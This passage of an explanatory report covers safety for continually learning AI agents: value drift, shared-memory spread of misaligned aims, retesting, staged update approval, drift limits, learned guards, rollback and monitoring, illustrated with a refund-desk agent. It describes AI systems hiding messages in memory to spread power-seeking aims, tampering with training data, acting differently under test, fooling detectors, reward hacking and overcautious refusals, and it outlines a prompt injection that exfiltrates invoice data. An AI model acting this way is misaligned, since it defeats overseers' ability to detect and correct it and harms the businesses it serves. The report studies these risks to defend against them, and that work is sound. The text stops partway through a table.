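Developers may ask for such reflection. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out the model's intended values, that it hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful thought. A new belief can also prompt a change of values. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that there is no sharp boundary between a person's future self and other people, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's.

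The third premise is the most disputed. One commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent that values three things would rewrite itself to value a simpler fourth, when it could use the fourth as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to check against, since an agent can't tell what to do from two rules that conflict. But people often handle such conflicts by following whichever value feels stronger at the time, or by adding an exception, so an agent may have no reason to adopt a simpler value even when one is available.

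Ngo himself gives several reasons for doubt. Agents may also want to preserve their existing values, which he calls conservatism. People rarely try to unify their tastes in food, and AI systems may need simplicity less than people do because they have fewer limits on size and data. Values can also narrow. An AI that values resources of every kind might come to value only money if money is the only resource in its later training. Ngo acknowledges that the whole idea is very speculative.

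*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides a partial test. Six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each started with an empty prompt, tried out drafts in test conversations and decided when to stop. The model had no assigned goal in a third of the 54 runs, was asked to make itself happier in another third, and was asked to improve itself in the rest. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model. No model adopted a value that favoured deception or power-seeking.

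However, in 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) appeared in an earlier prompt but not in a later one. In the run that looks most like value systematization, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt no longer contained the terms for helpfulness and uncertainty.

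The model may still have been just as helpful, because Stroganov measured values by the wording of the prompts, which can change without affecting behaviour. GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times in one run, yet in 20 blind comparisons of answers before and after a rewrite, neither version was reliably better. The models also had no job or customers, so the experiment can't show how they would reflect under pressure from work.

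In the survey of AI safety researchers that asked when learning agents would become widespread, eight of nine respondents expected learning agents built on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected the first transformative agents of this kind to drift significantly as a result. The samples are tiny and the questions concerned slightly different agents, but the answers suggest that researchers disagree more about what reflection will do than about whether agents will reflect. One respondent thought conflicts and unfamiliar situations were the most likely triggers, and saw less reason for an agent with a single dominant goal to change it.

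### Values that spread through shared memory

A conclusion that one instance of an agent reaches matters more if other instances inherit it. Alex Mallen sets out the danger in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*:

1. Developers will probably give the instances of an agent a shared long-term memory, because it helps with large projects.
2. A few instances may sometimes adopt a long-term aim that involves gaining influence.
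3. Such an aim gives an instance a reason to pass it on, because later instances that share it will help to achieve it. Wanting to finish the current task gives no such reason.

Therefore, influence-seeking aims are particularly likely to spread through memory, even if they are rare at first.

In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its company handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually it does nothing important about this, but occasionally it writes a note, in a form people can't read, that makes later instances care more about the issue. These instances could eventually care enough to try to take power over the company, perhaps by tampering with future models' training data. Mallen grants that the motive might be justifiable. Tests before release could easily miss the problem, because the aim was rare then and testers can't recreate months of notes that influenced one another.

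Like an infection, the aim spreads if each such note leads later instances to write more than one like it, on average, before somebody deletes it, and dies out if the average is below one.

There is some evidence that ideas can spread between AI systems. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuade users to post prompts online, which other people then use to call up the same personas. Agents can also influence each other directly. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a social network for AI agents on which one agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism. Other agents announced that they had joined and began to write its doctrine.

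Wang and colleagues treat this as a shared false belief, but it may have been role-play, which language models do readily. The researchers also chose striking cases, so their examples can't show how often agents ignore or correct each other. In another case, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key. Other agents joked along but also warned against using the key and advised replacing it.

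One objection to Mallen's argument is that careless work and reward hacking, which developers already see in training, would probably spread before power-seeking values. At a refund desk, for example, a note to skip the photo check because nobody looks at the photos might spread. Training before release puts a model under more pressure than competition among written notes does, so if training doesn't produce power-seeking values, that competition probably won't either. The counterargument is that an agent's work has lasting consequences in deployment, so the agent has more reason there than in training to care what its later versions will do.

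Mallen calls the risk speculative because there are no clear examples yet and nobody knows what kind of memory such values would spread through. He notes that developers would have an advantage, since the agent did not start out seriously misaligned and they can almost always reset it. They could also keep several separate memory stores, or store memory as text that people can read. But readable memory may work less well, and even ordinary text can carry a hidden message.

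### Changes that slip past the tests

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, examine a more general claim, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough changes, even if developers select for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Repeated changes to an agent's weights or memory alter its values, partly at random.
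2. There are many more ways to be misaligned than to be aligned, so random changes tend to lead away from alignment.
3. Developers undo the harmful changes that their tests detect, but the tests miss some.
4. The changes they miss remain and accumulate.

Therefore, if the tests never improve, the agent will eventually be misaligned in a way they cannot detect.

An illustration shows how small risks add up. Suppose an agent is updated every day, and each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a harmful change that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such change in a year is

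$$1 - 0.999^{365} \approx 31\%.$$

The 0.1% is invented. The formula also assumes that each day's outcome is independent of the others, but an agent with a bad reward may face the same danger every day while another agent faces none. Suppose one agent in ten has a bad reward and a 1% daily chance of going wrong, and the others have no risk. The average daily chance is still 0.1%, but the chance that an agent picked at random goes wrong within a year falls to about 10%. For an agent with the bad reward, it is about 97%.

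Staff can also correct faults later, so the chance that the agent is faulty on a given day is lower than 31%, which is the chance that a harmful change ever happens. If staff find and repair each fault after 30 days on average, the agent will be faulty only about 3% of the time. The hypothesis therefore depends on faults that nobody ever notices. If half of the harmful changes are of this kind, the chance that the agent has at least one of them after a year is about 17%, and it keeps rising.

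Nobody knows how quickly agents' behaviour diverges in real deployments. Chu cites simulations in which it diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, which would take five days at the refund desk. He treats this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real cases may vary more or less than the simulated ones.

Clymer and colleagues object to the second premise. Misalignment that survives testing must stay hidden, and hidden misalignment is a rather specific state too. For random changes to favour it, many more sets of weights would have to produce hidden misalignment than alignment. There would also have to be a path between the two groups along which performance stays good, and training would have to end up in the larger group more often. As far as they know, nobody has tested these claims.

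They also built two simple models of drift. The first simulates 10,000 agents that start aligned. Each has its own chance of drifting, and its misalignment is either detectable or not. At every step, developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones that inherit traits from the remaining population. Alignment fell only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Developers caught the fast drifters early, and slower ones took their place. With fewer slow drifters at the start, much more misalignment built up before the decline levelled off.

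In the second model, an AI trains against a detector of misalignment and can gradually learn to fool it. Each correction makes the AI more aligned but the detector slightly less reliable. Alignment eventually collapses unless fooling the detector also makes the AI worse at its work. It is not known whether fooling a detector would make real AI systems worse at theirs.

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument about groups of agents that train only on their own output. Let $\pi^*$ be the behaviour that people consider safe, and $\Theta_t$ the agents' weights after $t$ rounds. Without outside correction,

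$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t),$$

where $I$ measures how much information the weights contain about safe behaviour. The agents can lose this information but cannot regain it by themselves. The inequality doesn't prove that they will lose any, since it also holds if the weights never change.

The loss occurs in a further step, when rare behaviour drops out of the training data. If a behaviour has probability $q$, a sample of $N$ cases contains no example of it with probability $(1-q)^N$. Suppose the refund agent rejects one kind of fraud once in 1,000 cases. A batch of 1,000 cases then has about a 37% chance of containing no example, and an update on that batch does nothing directly to preserve the skill. Wang and colleagues conclude that isolated agents will typically become less safe. This conclusion doesn't cover a refund agent whose mistakes staff correct, because that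 agent isn't isolated.

Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the first part of their hypothesis, that systems drift when nothing selects for alignment. They trained LLaMA-3-70B-instruct on ordinary instructions and answers that neither rewarded nor punished misalignment. Then they gave it emails in which it had to choose between obeying the law and preserving itself. In one, it could give lawmakers an honest assessment of off-switches for AI or exaggerate the dangers. The model drifted very little. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They call the results mixed and inconclusive. Because the experiment didn't select for alignment, it could not test whether misalignment slips past fixed tests.

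Other evidence is also mixed. Clymer and colleagues cite research showing that training on harmless data removed some of a model's safety training, and that training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in honesty or harmlessness, and its written reasoning still appears mostly benign. They guess that the hypothesis will prove wrong or cause little trouble in practice. They point out that some people keep roughly the same values for a decade, and that developers can use AI to improve their tests. However, they expect models to get better at hiding misalignment, and longer memories could make agents drift faster. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a company that keeps updating its agent but never changes its tests.

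### Faults that learning could repair

An agent that can learn bad values can also learn better ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) argues that developers can't align a model once and for all, because laws and norms change and new faults come to light after release. It describes repeated alignment as minimising

$$L_{\text{align}} = L_{\text{pref}}^{(t)}(\theta) + \lambda R(\pi_\theta, \pi_{<t}) - \gamma M_{<t}.$$

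The first term measures how poorly the agent meets people's current preferences. The second penalises it for moving away from behaviour that people approved earlier, and the third rewards it for keeping a record of past preferences. If a new law gave customers more time to return goods, the refund agent would learn the new limit through the first term, and the other two would help it keep the rest of the policy. Those two terms would also preserve any earlier mistake that people had approved without noticing.

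The essay on risks suggests that quickly retraining an agent after it makes a mistake could work better than the usual remedy of adding a line to its instructions. But a method that teaches skills well may not teach values equally well.

Readable memory would help too, because overseers could inspect what an agent has concluded as well as what it does. One reader of the essay suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be harder to fake than its answers. An agent that remembers its past decisions could also explain in June why it refused a refund in March, while a system without that memory can only guess. The agent's explanation is useful only if the agent is honest.

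Some of the surveyed researchers expected learning to make small faults easier to fix. One proposed adding labelled examples of good and bad behaviour to an agent's memory. A refund desk could try this today, but the experiments on memories of harmless work suggested that stored refusals can make an agent overcautious.

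## Testing and approving what an agent has learned

Learning may fix an agent's faults or add new ones, so the test done before release goes out of date. The company needs to test the agent again as it learns, and it needs a way to withhold each change from customers until it has the results.

### How long a test stays valid

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant, to illustrate the problem. CodeBot's weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. These findings can become outdated within six months even if nobody misuses the tool. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object to its refusals and explain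 that they are testing their own systems. Most are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns to comply when people push back. It may also learn to recognise a test and behave more cautiously during one than in normal use.

The Initiative describes such a test result as having a half-life. Suppose the refund agent has a 3% chance each week of changing its decision on any given test case. After $n$ weeks, the share of cases on which it has never changed its decision is $0.97^n$, which falls to half after about 23 weeks. Real agents may change much less evenly. The simulated customer-service agent that suddenly became less safe at round 60 had looked stable until then, so an expiry date alone would be a poor guide to when to retest. A shop could also retest its agent after every 2,000 new notes, after any change to the weights, and whenever the approval rate leaves its usual range.

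In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she updated in February 2026, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan points out that developers designed today's safety tests for static models and that the tests cost too much to repeat continually. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce about 263 million versions a year. She suggests that the seriousness of the problem will depend on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are.

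Frequent tests can also become less useful because the agent may learn from them. If the refund agent writes notes during a test, it will have them when it next sees the same cases. The shop can prevent this by switching off learning during tests and deleting anything the agent writes. But a supplier that releases only the versions that do well on a particular test will still tend to pick ones that suit that test. Suppose it trains 30 candidates that all decide 90% of cases correctly and tests them on the same 500 cases. If their errors are independent, the best candidate will score nearly 93% by luck. The supplier therefore needs a second set of cases that it uses only to test the winner.

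### Testing many possible histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing an agent's trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and give each copy a different history. They would pause learning at regular intervals to measure what each copy can do and tends to do. The cases in each history could come from a script, simulated customers or the agent's own choices. Simulated customers would be especially useful for the refund agent because easy refunds attract more claims, an effect that a fixed script cannot reproduce.

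Such tests could estimate how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour, and how much effort an attacker would need to corrupt a copy that behaves well. The results could also be used to train a program to forecast behaviour after release. Each training example would combine the agent's state, the experience that followed and the behaviour that evaluators measured later. For example, the program might use the refund agent's current notes and the usual January rush of returns to estimate a 30% chance that the approval rate will pass 70% by February. The manager could then correct the notes in time to prevent the losses. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a forecaster of this kind for learning within a single session, but forecasting months of lasting changes is much harder.

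The sandbox would be expensive for a small company. To give 100 copies of the refund agent six months of experience each, a supplier would have to simulate 3.6 million conversations. Testing every copy on 500 cases once a month would add 300,000 more. At an assumed two cents per conversation, the total would be $78,000, compared with $10 for one run of the 500 cases. A supplier with 500 client shops could spread that cost across them, but it would have to pay again after any major change to the agent or to how it learns.

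Testing 100 histories can still miss a problem. If 2% of ordinary histories lead to a bad version, there is about a 13% chance that none of the 100 copies will show it, even though about ten of 500 shops would end up with a bad version.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also discuss two obstacles that more copies may not overcome. An agent could be chaotic in the mathematical sense, so that tiny differences between two copies grow exponentially:

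$$|\delta_t| \approx |\delta_0|\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the initial difference, $\delta_t$ is the difference after time $t$, and $\lambda$ is how fast it grows. If the difference doubles every week, measuring the agent's starting state ten times more precisely extends reliable forecasts by only about 3.3 weeks. Weather forecasts have the same limitation.

The other obstacle is that an agent may have several stable patterns of behaviour, which mathematicians call attractors. All 100 copies might settle into a sensible refund policy, while an unusual run of cases pushes one shop's agent into refusing almost everybody. No number of good histories can prove that an agent has no bad patterns. An attacker can also look for sequences of cases that the evaluators never tried.

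Nobody knows how common these problems are in today's agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend testing existing systems to find out, and building new agents to be easier to forecast. For example, a developer could choose update rules that shrink the differences between copies, or stop an agent from learning further once forecasts are no longer reliable. But they acknowledge that developers can ignore this advice and that a more predictable agent may learn less.

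### Approving an update, step by step

Trajectory tests cannot show whether a shop should accept the particular notes its agent wrote last week. Software companies often release new code in stages, and they can do much the same with what an agent has learned.

The process starts with detailed logs of what a model learned in deployment, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring. For each note, the refund agent's log would need to include the conversation that led to it, the feedback the agent received, and any older notes it read at the time. For a change to the weights, the log would need to include the training data and the reward rules. Without these records, a manager who finds a bad lesson cannot trace where it came from or what else it influenced.

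The new lessons then stay in a separate store that the working agent cannot read. A weekly batch would hold about 1,400 notes. The delay makes some notes less useful, such as a note that a courier is on strike, but a manager could approve a few urgent ones by hand. Delay is a bigger problem for live training of the weights, because the delayed data no longer match the version in use.

Next, the current version and the proposed one take the same tests with learning switched off. Some cases should be old ones for which staff have agreed on the correct answers, including frauds too rare to turn up in an average week. Others should reflect recent events, such as a change of policy. The shop should look at individual cases as well as the total score. A version that corrects 20 old errors and makes 12 new ones makes eight fewer errors overall, but all 12 new errors might involve the same type of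 fraud.

The tests also have to cover behaviour that the update was not meant to affect. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that was rewarded for a "Nerdy" personality and started mentioning goblins more often. That side effect was harmless, but a reward for friendliness could just as unexpectedly make the refund agent careless with customers' addresses.

Sometimes nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether an agent treats equivalent cases alike:

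$$d(x) = d(f(x)).$$

Here $d$ is the agent's decision, $x$ is a case, and $f$ changes something about the case that should not affect the decision. Chan's example is a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, even after the laws change. The shop could submit the same claim once politely and once furiously. This would expose an agent that gives in to angry customers, but not one that gives in to everybody. She notes that such tests have not yet been tried on continual learning and are probably not enough on their own.

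If the batch fails, the shop can split it in half, test each half and keep dividing the one that fails. If a single note caused the failure, the shop will find it among 1,400 in about 11 rounds. But the failure may come from several notes in combination. Zhao and colleagues found in experiments that retrieving several harmless memories together could make an agent less safe.

An update that passes should go to a small share of customers first. If the shop sends 10% of its requests to the new version, it would need about nine days to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 60% to 70%. By then another weekly batch of notes would be waiting. A supplier that pools results from 500 shops could have enough cases within hours, although some consequences, such as customers returning with more false claims, would still take weeks to appear.

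During the trial, the shop compares payments, complaints and the share of cases that staff have to reverse. Staff should also judge a random sample of decisions without knowing which version made them.

Finally, the operator keeps the update or rolls it back, ideally by rules it set before seeing the results. It should save the weights, notes, tools and scaffold together, because restoring the old weights but leaving the new notes in place creates a combination nobody has tested.

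### Limits on drift

A long series of approved updates can still take an agent far from the version that went through the full test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore proposes drift bounds, which would keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of its tested state and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far. One possible measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers also use to limit changes during training. Averaged over different kinds of request, it is

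$$\bar D = \sum_k w_k\,D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_t(\cdot \mid k)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid k)\right).$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$ are the decision probabilities of the tested and current versions. Zero means the two versions behave identically.

A small average can hide a large change. Suppose one request in 1,000 involves a particular fraud, which the tested version approves 1% of the time. After six months the agent approves it 90% of the time but treats every other request exactly as before. For this fraud, the divergence is

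$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.82.$$

The average change across all requests is only 0.0038. Raising the chance of approval from 60% to just over 64% on every request would give about the same average. Even if the agent approved the fraud every time, the average would reach only 0.0046, so a limit of 0.005 would never catch the change. The fraud may also become more common once people discover that it works.

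The shop can set a separate limit for each kind of request. But at 200 requests a day, this fraud turns up only once every five days, so staff would have to write artificial examples to measure how the agent responds. They can do that only for kinds of fraud they have thought of.

A strict limit also hinders useful learning. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, the agent should make different decisions. The company could test the changed agent in full and make it the new reference for measuring drift. But if the company changed the reference after every small update, the limit would no longer restrict the total change.

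The Initiative also proposes separating the stable parts of a model, which produce safe behaviour, from the parts that learn. Chan makes a related suggestion, using the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web. In that web, new experience easily changes beliefs at the edge but rarely those at the centre, such as the rules of logic. She asks whether a neural network could protect a similar core, and how anyone could ensure that the core held the right values. But a protected core may not be enough, since notes made agents less safe in the memory experiments even though the agents' weights never changed.

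### Experiments with supervised learning

Researchers have begun to build automatic supervisors into the learning process. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied one in models that train on exercises they set themselves, using Absolute Zero, which had made coding models far more likely to write malware, and the similar R-Zero. The supervisor, a separate language model, reviewed the exercises, plans, reasoning, answers and results. It pointed out problems without giving solutions, and a summary of its comments went into the learning model's instructions for the next round. It did not approve or block the model's updates.

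The results in the table are percentages. "Attacks" is the average rate of harmful responses over three safety tests, so lower is better. "Resistance" is the share of 41 cases in which the model did not repeat a harmful habit that had earned good ratings, so higher is better.

| Method and model size | Attacks before training | Attacks after, no supervisor | Attacks after, with supervisor | Resistance before training | Resistance after, no supervisor | Resistance after, with supervisor |
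|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, coding, 3 billion | 15.6 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Absolute Zero, general, 7 billion | 20.9 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 56.1 | 36.6 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero, coding, 7 billion | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 61.0 |
| Absolute Zero, coding, 14 billion | 13.7 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 73.2 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| R-Zero, 4 billion | 20.1 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 56.1 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
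| R-Zero, 8 billion | 19.2 | 12.8 | 7.9 | 61.0 | 34.1 | 73.2 |

The supervisor lowered the attack rate for all six models, and average scores in coding and mathematics changed by less than two percentage points. But two models remained easier to attack than before they trained themselves, and three remained less resistant to bad habits. A fixed set of safety instructions provided part of the benefit without a supervisor. In the largest R-Zero model, for instance, the instructions lowered the attack rate from 12.8% to 11.2% and raised resistance to bad habits from 34.1% to 43.9%.

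One of the resistance cases closely resembles the refund desk. The model's records showed that refunds had earned high ratings and explaining the policy had earned low ones. A model trained without the supervisor paid the refund at once, while one trained with the supervisor explained the policy. However, no model in the table resisted in more than four of the ten customer-service cases. The supervisor's instructions also warned against needless gifts and other ways of pleasing users for good ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the coaching's similarity to the test.

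In these runs the supervisor reviewed everything. Shi and colleagues also varied the share of material reviewed on two models and found that reviewing 30 to 40% gave nearly all the benefit. A simple explanation is that common faults recur. If a fault appears 20 times in a batch and the supervisor reads a random 35%, they will almost certainly see it at least once. If it appears only once, they have a 65% chance of missing it. The result supports sampling as a way to improve average behaviour, but not as protection against a rare, serious mistake.

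The supervisor's feedback on whether the answers worked mattered most. Removing it worsened the scores by 14.3% on average, compared with 6.2% for feedback on the model's reasoning and 1.7% for feedback on the answers themselves. A stronger supervisor helped only modestly. This suggests that a refund shop would gain more from finding out which past decisions were correct than from buying a stronger supervisor, although it has no program that can check refunds the way one can check code.

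The supervisor added little time. A training step for the 8-billion-weight model took 19.3 minutes instead of 17.4. But for all except the largest model, the supervisor occupied four of the server's eight processors, so it used more computing power than the extra time suggests.

In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead froze the model that did the work and let its safeguards learn. One safeguard was a set of written safety rules, memories, skills and permissions, which changed after every task. The other was a smaller guard model that classified the agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its weights changed only after experience from 512 tasks had accumulated.

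On a stream of 1,024 tasks, SafeCoEvo could use only experience from earlier tasks, as it would in deployment. It ended 14.0% of tasks unsafely, compared with 24.1% for SHE, the best competing method, which also learned from experience. SafeCoEvo also completed more tasks, 76.1% against 63.9%, so it did not become safer just by refusing tasks. On 300 separate tasks, with learning switched off, SafeCoEvo ended 7.7% unsafely and SHE 29.2%. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the tasks deliberately included attacks and hazards, and about three quarters ended unsafely without safeguards.

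Most of the improvement came from the written safeguards. On the 300 separate tasks, the system had the same rate of unsafe outcomes whether or not the guard's weights had changed. Giving the guard more experience reduced the rate to 5.7%, a difference of only six tasks. This is encouraging for people who want what an agent learns to stay readable, because a person can inspect the written safeguards.

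### Who checks the checker

A safeguard that learns can also go wrong. SafeCoEvo used a penalty to keep its guard from moving too far from the original version, and 200 separate validation tasks to choose the final one. On two outside tests, the updated guard caught slightly more unsafe cases but also raised slightly more false alarms. On one of them, it still missed about a quarter of the unsafe cases.

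The guard also learned from unusually good feedback, because the benchmark labeled each outcome as safe or unsafe after the task. A shop has no such labels, and a guard that learned from star ratings might start to treat correct refusals as mistakes. The agent and its guard would then drift in the same direction and agree more and more.

Suppose the refund agent makes 20 wrong decisions a day and an independent guard misses 10% of them, so two get through. If the guard has learned to make the same mistake as the agent in half of these cases, it will miss all ten of those and one of the other ten. Eleven will then get through, even though the guard may raise fewer alarms than before. Using a guard from another developer would help only if the two models had learned different things.

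Freezing the guard prevents it from drifting, but it becomes outdated as the agent learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor adjusted to the released version of the agent may raise false alarms about things the agent has since learned to do correctly, and may miss new kinds of failure. The company could instead update the guard less often than the agent, using separate evidence, and put each update through its own approval process.

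The chain of checkers has to end in evidence that none of them can change. For the shop, this could be a set of cases that staff judged by hand and that neither the agent nor the guard may learn from. Staff could also add 20 deliberately bad notes to a batch in the closed test environment and count how many the guard catches. If it catches 16, they know roughly how well it detects bad notes of that kind. They would have to keep inventing new kinds, since a guard can become good at catching the kinds used in earlier tests and still miss others.

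### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version of an agent changes what it does next but does not undo the effects of its past actions. Suppose a bad note enters the refund agent's memory in week 10 and causes 20 extra refunds a day. If the manager discovers it six weeks later, the shop has already paid about 840 refunds it should have refused. Some customers might return the money if asked, but if the agent disclosed a customer's address in an email, the shop cannot make that address private again.

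Going back to the version from week 9 would also erase good lessons, such as what the agent had since learned about a new courier. If the shop kept a complete log, it could restore the old version and repeat the later learning without the bad case or anything derived from it. That would take time, and the rebuilt agent would need testing because it might learn something different the second time.

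The lesson may also have spread to other agents. If 500 shops share a memory store, resetting one agent achieves little while the note remains there, because the agent will read it again. Other agents may have rewritten the note in their own words, so searching for the original text won't find every copy. The supplier would have to trace which agents read it and what they wrote afterwards. It should also keep conversations from the faulty period out of the training data for its next model.

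Customers learn as well. People who found that arguing brings a refund will keep arguing after the rollback, and some may have told others. The restored version may face far more false claims than when the shop first tested it, so its old test results no longer fully apply.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which would automatically pause learning or roll it back when a monitor detects that an agent is becoming unpredictable. Reacting quickly limits the damage, but a sensitive circuit breaker would also discard useful learning after false alarms. Pausing first and rolling back only after a person has looked at the evidence would preserve more of that learning, provided the agent does not keep making harmful payments during the review.

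### Looking inside the network

All these tests examine behaviour, and they can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations an agent might face. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares them to a driving test for a car that later rebuilds its own engine. It suggests also checking whether the brakes are still connected, which in a neural network would mean finding the internal mechanisms that produce refusals and checking after each update that they still work.

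This approach belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features responsible for refusals, a developer could examine those features instead of testing the agent on a very large number of harmful requests. An automatic check might need little enough computation to run on every update. It might also detect problems early, because the features could weaken well before the agent failed an ordinary test.

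The methods for doing this are not ready. Chan reports that probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, can match language models at classifying dangerous content for a fraction of the cost. But researchers had not yet applied them to continual learning when she gave the talk, and an update may change the signals that a probe relies on. A basic probe calculates

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h,$$

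where $h$ is a list of numbers from inside the network and $w$ is a pattern that researchers found in the tested version. If an update rotates the network's internal signal for refusal by 60 degrees away from $w$, the score falls by half, even if the agent refuses exactly as before. The opposite error is more dangerous. The signal may stay the same while later parts of the network stop responding to it, and the probe would then report that nothing had changed.

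The Initiative says that researchers don't yet have mature ways to track such mechanisms as an agent learns. Until they do, a changed reading is a good reason to run more tests, but tests shouldn't be skipped just because the reading stayed the same. This kind of check would be of little use for the refund agent in its present form, because the agent's notes can lead it to overpay without changing any mechanism in its frozen model.

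## Monitoring what agents do, and the limits of human attention

A test shows how an agent behaves in the cases somebody thought to include. Someone has to watch the agent work to find out what it does with real customers. Monitoring matters more for an agent that learns, because its test results go out of date sooner. Most agents act too often for a person to review every action, so software usually selects which ones a person sees.

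### From an action to a decision

At the refund desk, the scaffold logs each action, such as an $80 payment for a lost parcel. A monitor, which may be fixed rules or another AI model, reads the log and raises an alert if something looks wrong. A staff member reviews the alert and decides whether to allow the payment, block it or pause the agent.

A harmful action gets through if any part of this chain fails. Suppose the log captures 98% of harmful actions in enough detail, the monitor flags 90% of those, the reviewer recognises 60% of the flagged ones, and staff act in time in 80% of the cases they recognise. The chain then stops

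$$0.98 \times 0.90 \times 0.60 \times 0.80 \approx 42\%$$

of harmful actions. A perfect monitor would raise this only to 47%, while a reviewer who recognised 90% of the flagged cases would raise it to about 64%.

The log has to record where an agent's data came from as well as what the agent did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy raw invoice data into a file, and some steps later it asks permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only somebody who knows where the contents came from can see the problem. With a learning agent, the step that caused the problem may have happened weeks earlier, so the log also has to record which notes the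 agent read before each decision.

### Before, during and after

A person can approve an action in advance, watch the agent live or audit its work later. Developers who use agents do all three. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also set limits before the agent started and worked out plans with it.

Requiring approval in advance slows the agent down, while live monitoring lets some mistakes through before anyone reacts. A later audit gives reviewers time to think, but by then a mistaken payment has already reached the customer.

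Auditing a task afterward can also take more work than doing it. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that answered a trivia question about which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an auditor would need half an hour to read them.

Checking only the answer is quicker, but it can miss a faulty method, as the fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows. Researchers there were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary laboratory tasks, including comparing how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within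 the permitted error and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's working. With another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

The lead researcher also had a quick way to check an analysis of leg movements. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so their lines on a graph should move in opposite directions. If they don't, an earlier step in the analysis is wrong. But this check can miss errors. For example, Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame without visibly changing the graph.

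Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need a few signs chosen for the task, not a stream of everything the agent does. If a refund agent may be learning to give in to pressure, overseers could compare how often it pays customers who argue with how often it pays those who don't. Such statistics can reveal drift that no single payment would. At 200 requests a day, a jump in approvals from 60% to 70% would probably show within a day.

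Companies often watch a system closely at first and then relax, which makes sense only if the system then stays the same. Google's Duplex, for example, telephoned restaurants to book tables. When Google introduced it to a new kind of call, experienced operators supervised it live until it reached the required quality, as Shivam recounts in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (2026).

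### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so each day it raises 9 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 334 hours, which would require 42 people each working eight hours without a break.

The share of alerts that are correct is the monitor's precision. If $N$ is the number of actions, $h$ the number of harmful ones, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate,

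$$\text{precision} = \frac{rh}{rh + f(N-h)} = \frac{9}{9 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.09\%.$$

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real, because harmless actions are so common that even a monitor with a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

A lower false-alarm rate and narrower permissions both help a great deal. Suppose the company removes permissions the agents don't need, so that 950,000 of the daily actions cannot do serious harm and no longer need monitoring. The table uses the simplifying assumption that the same 10 harmful actions remain among the other 50,000.

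| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Harmful actions flagged | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
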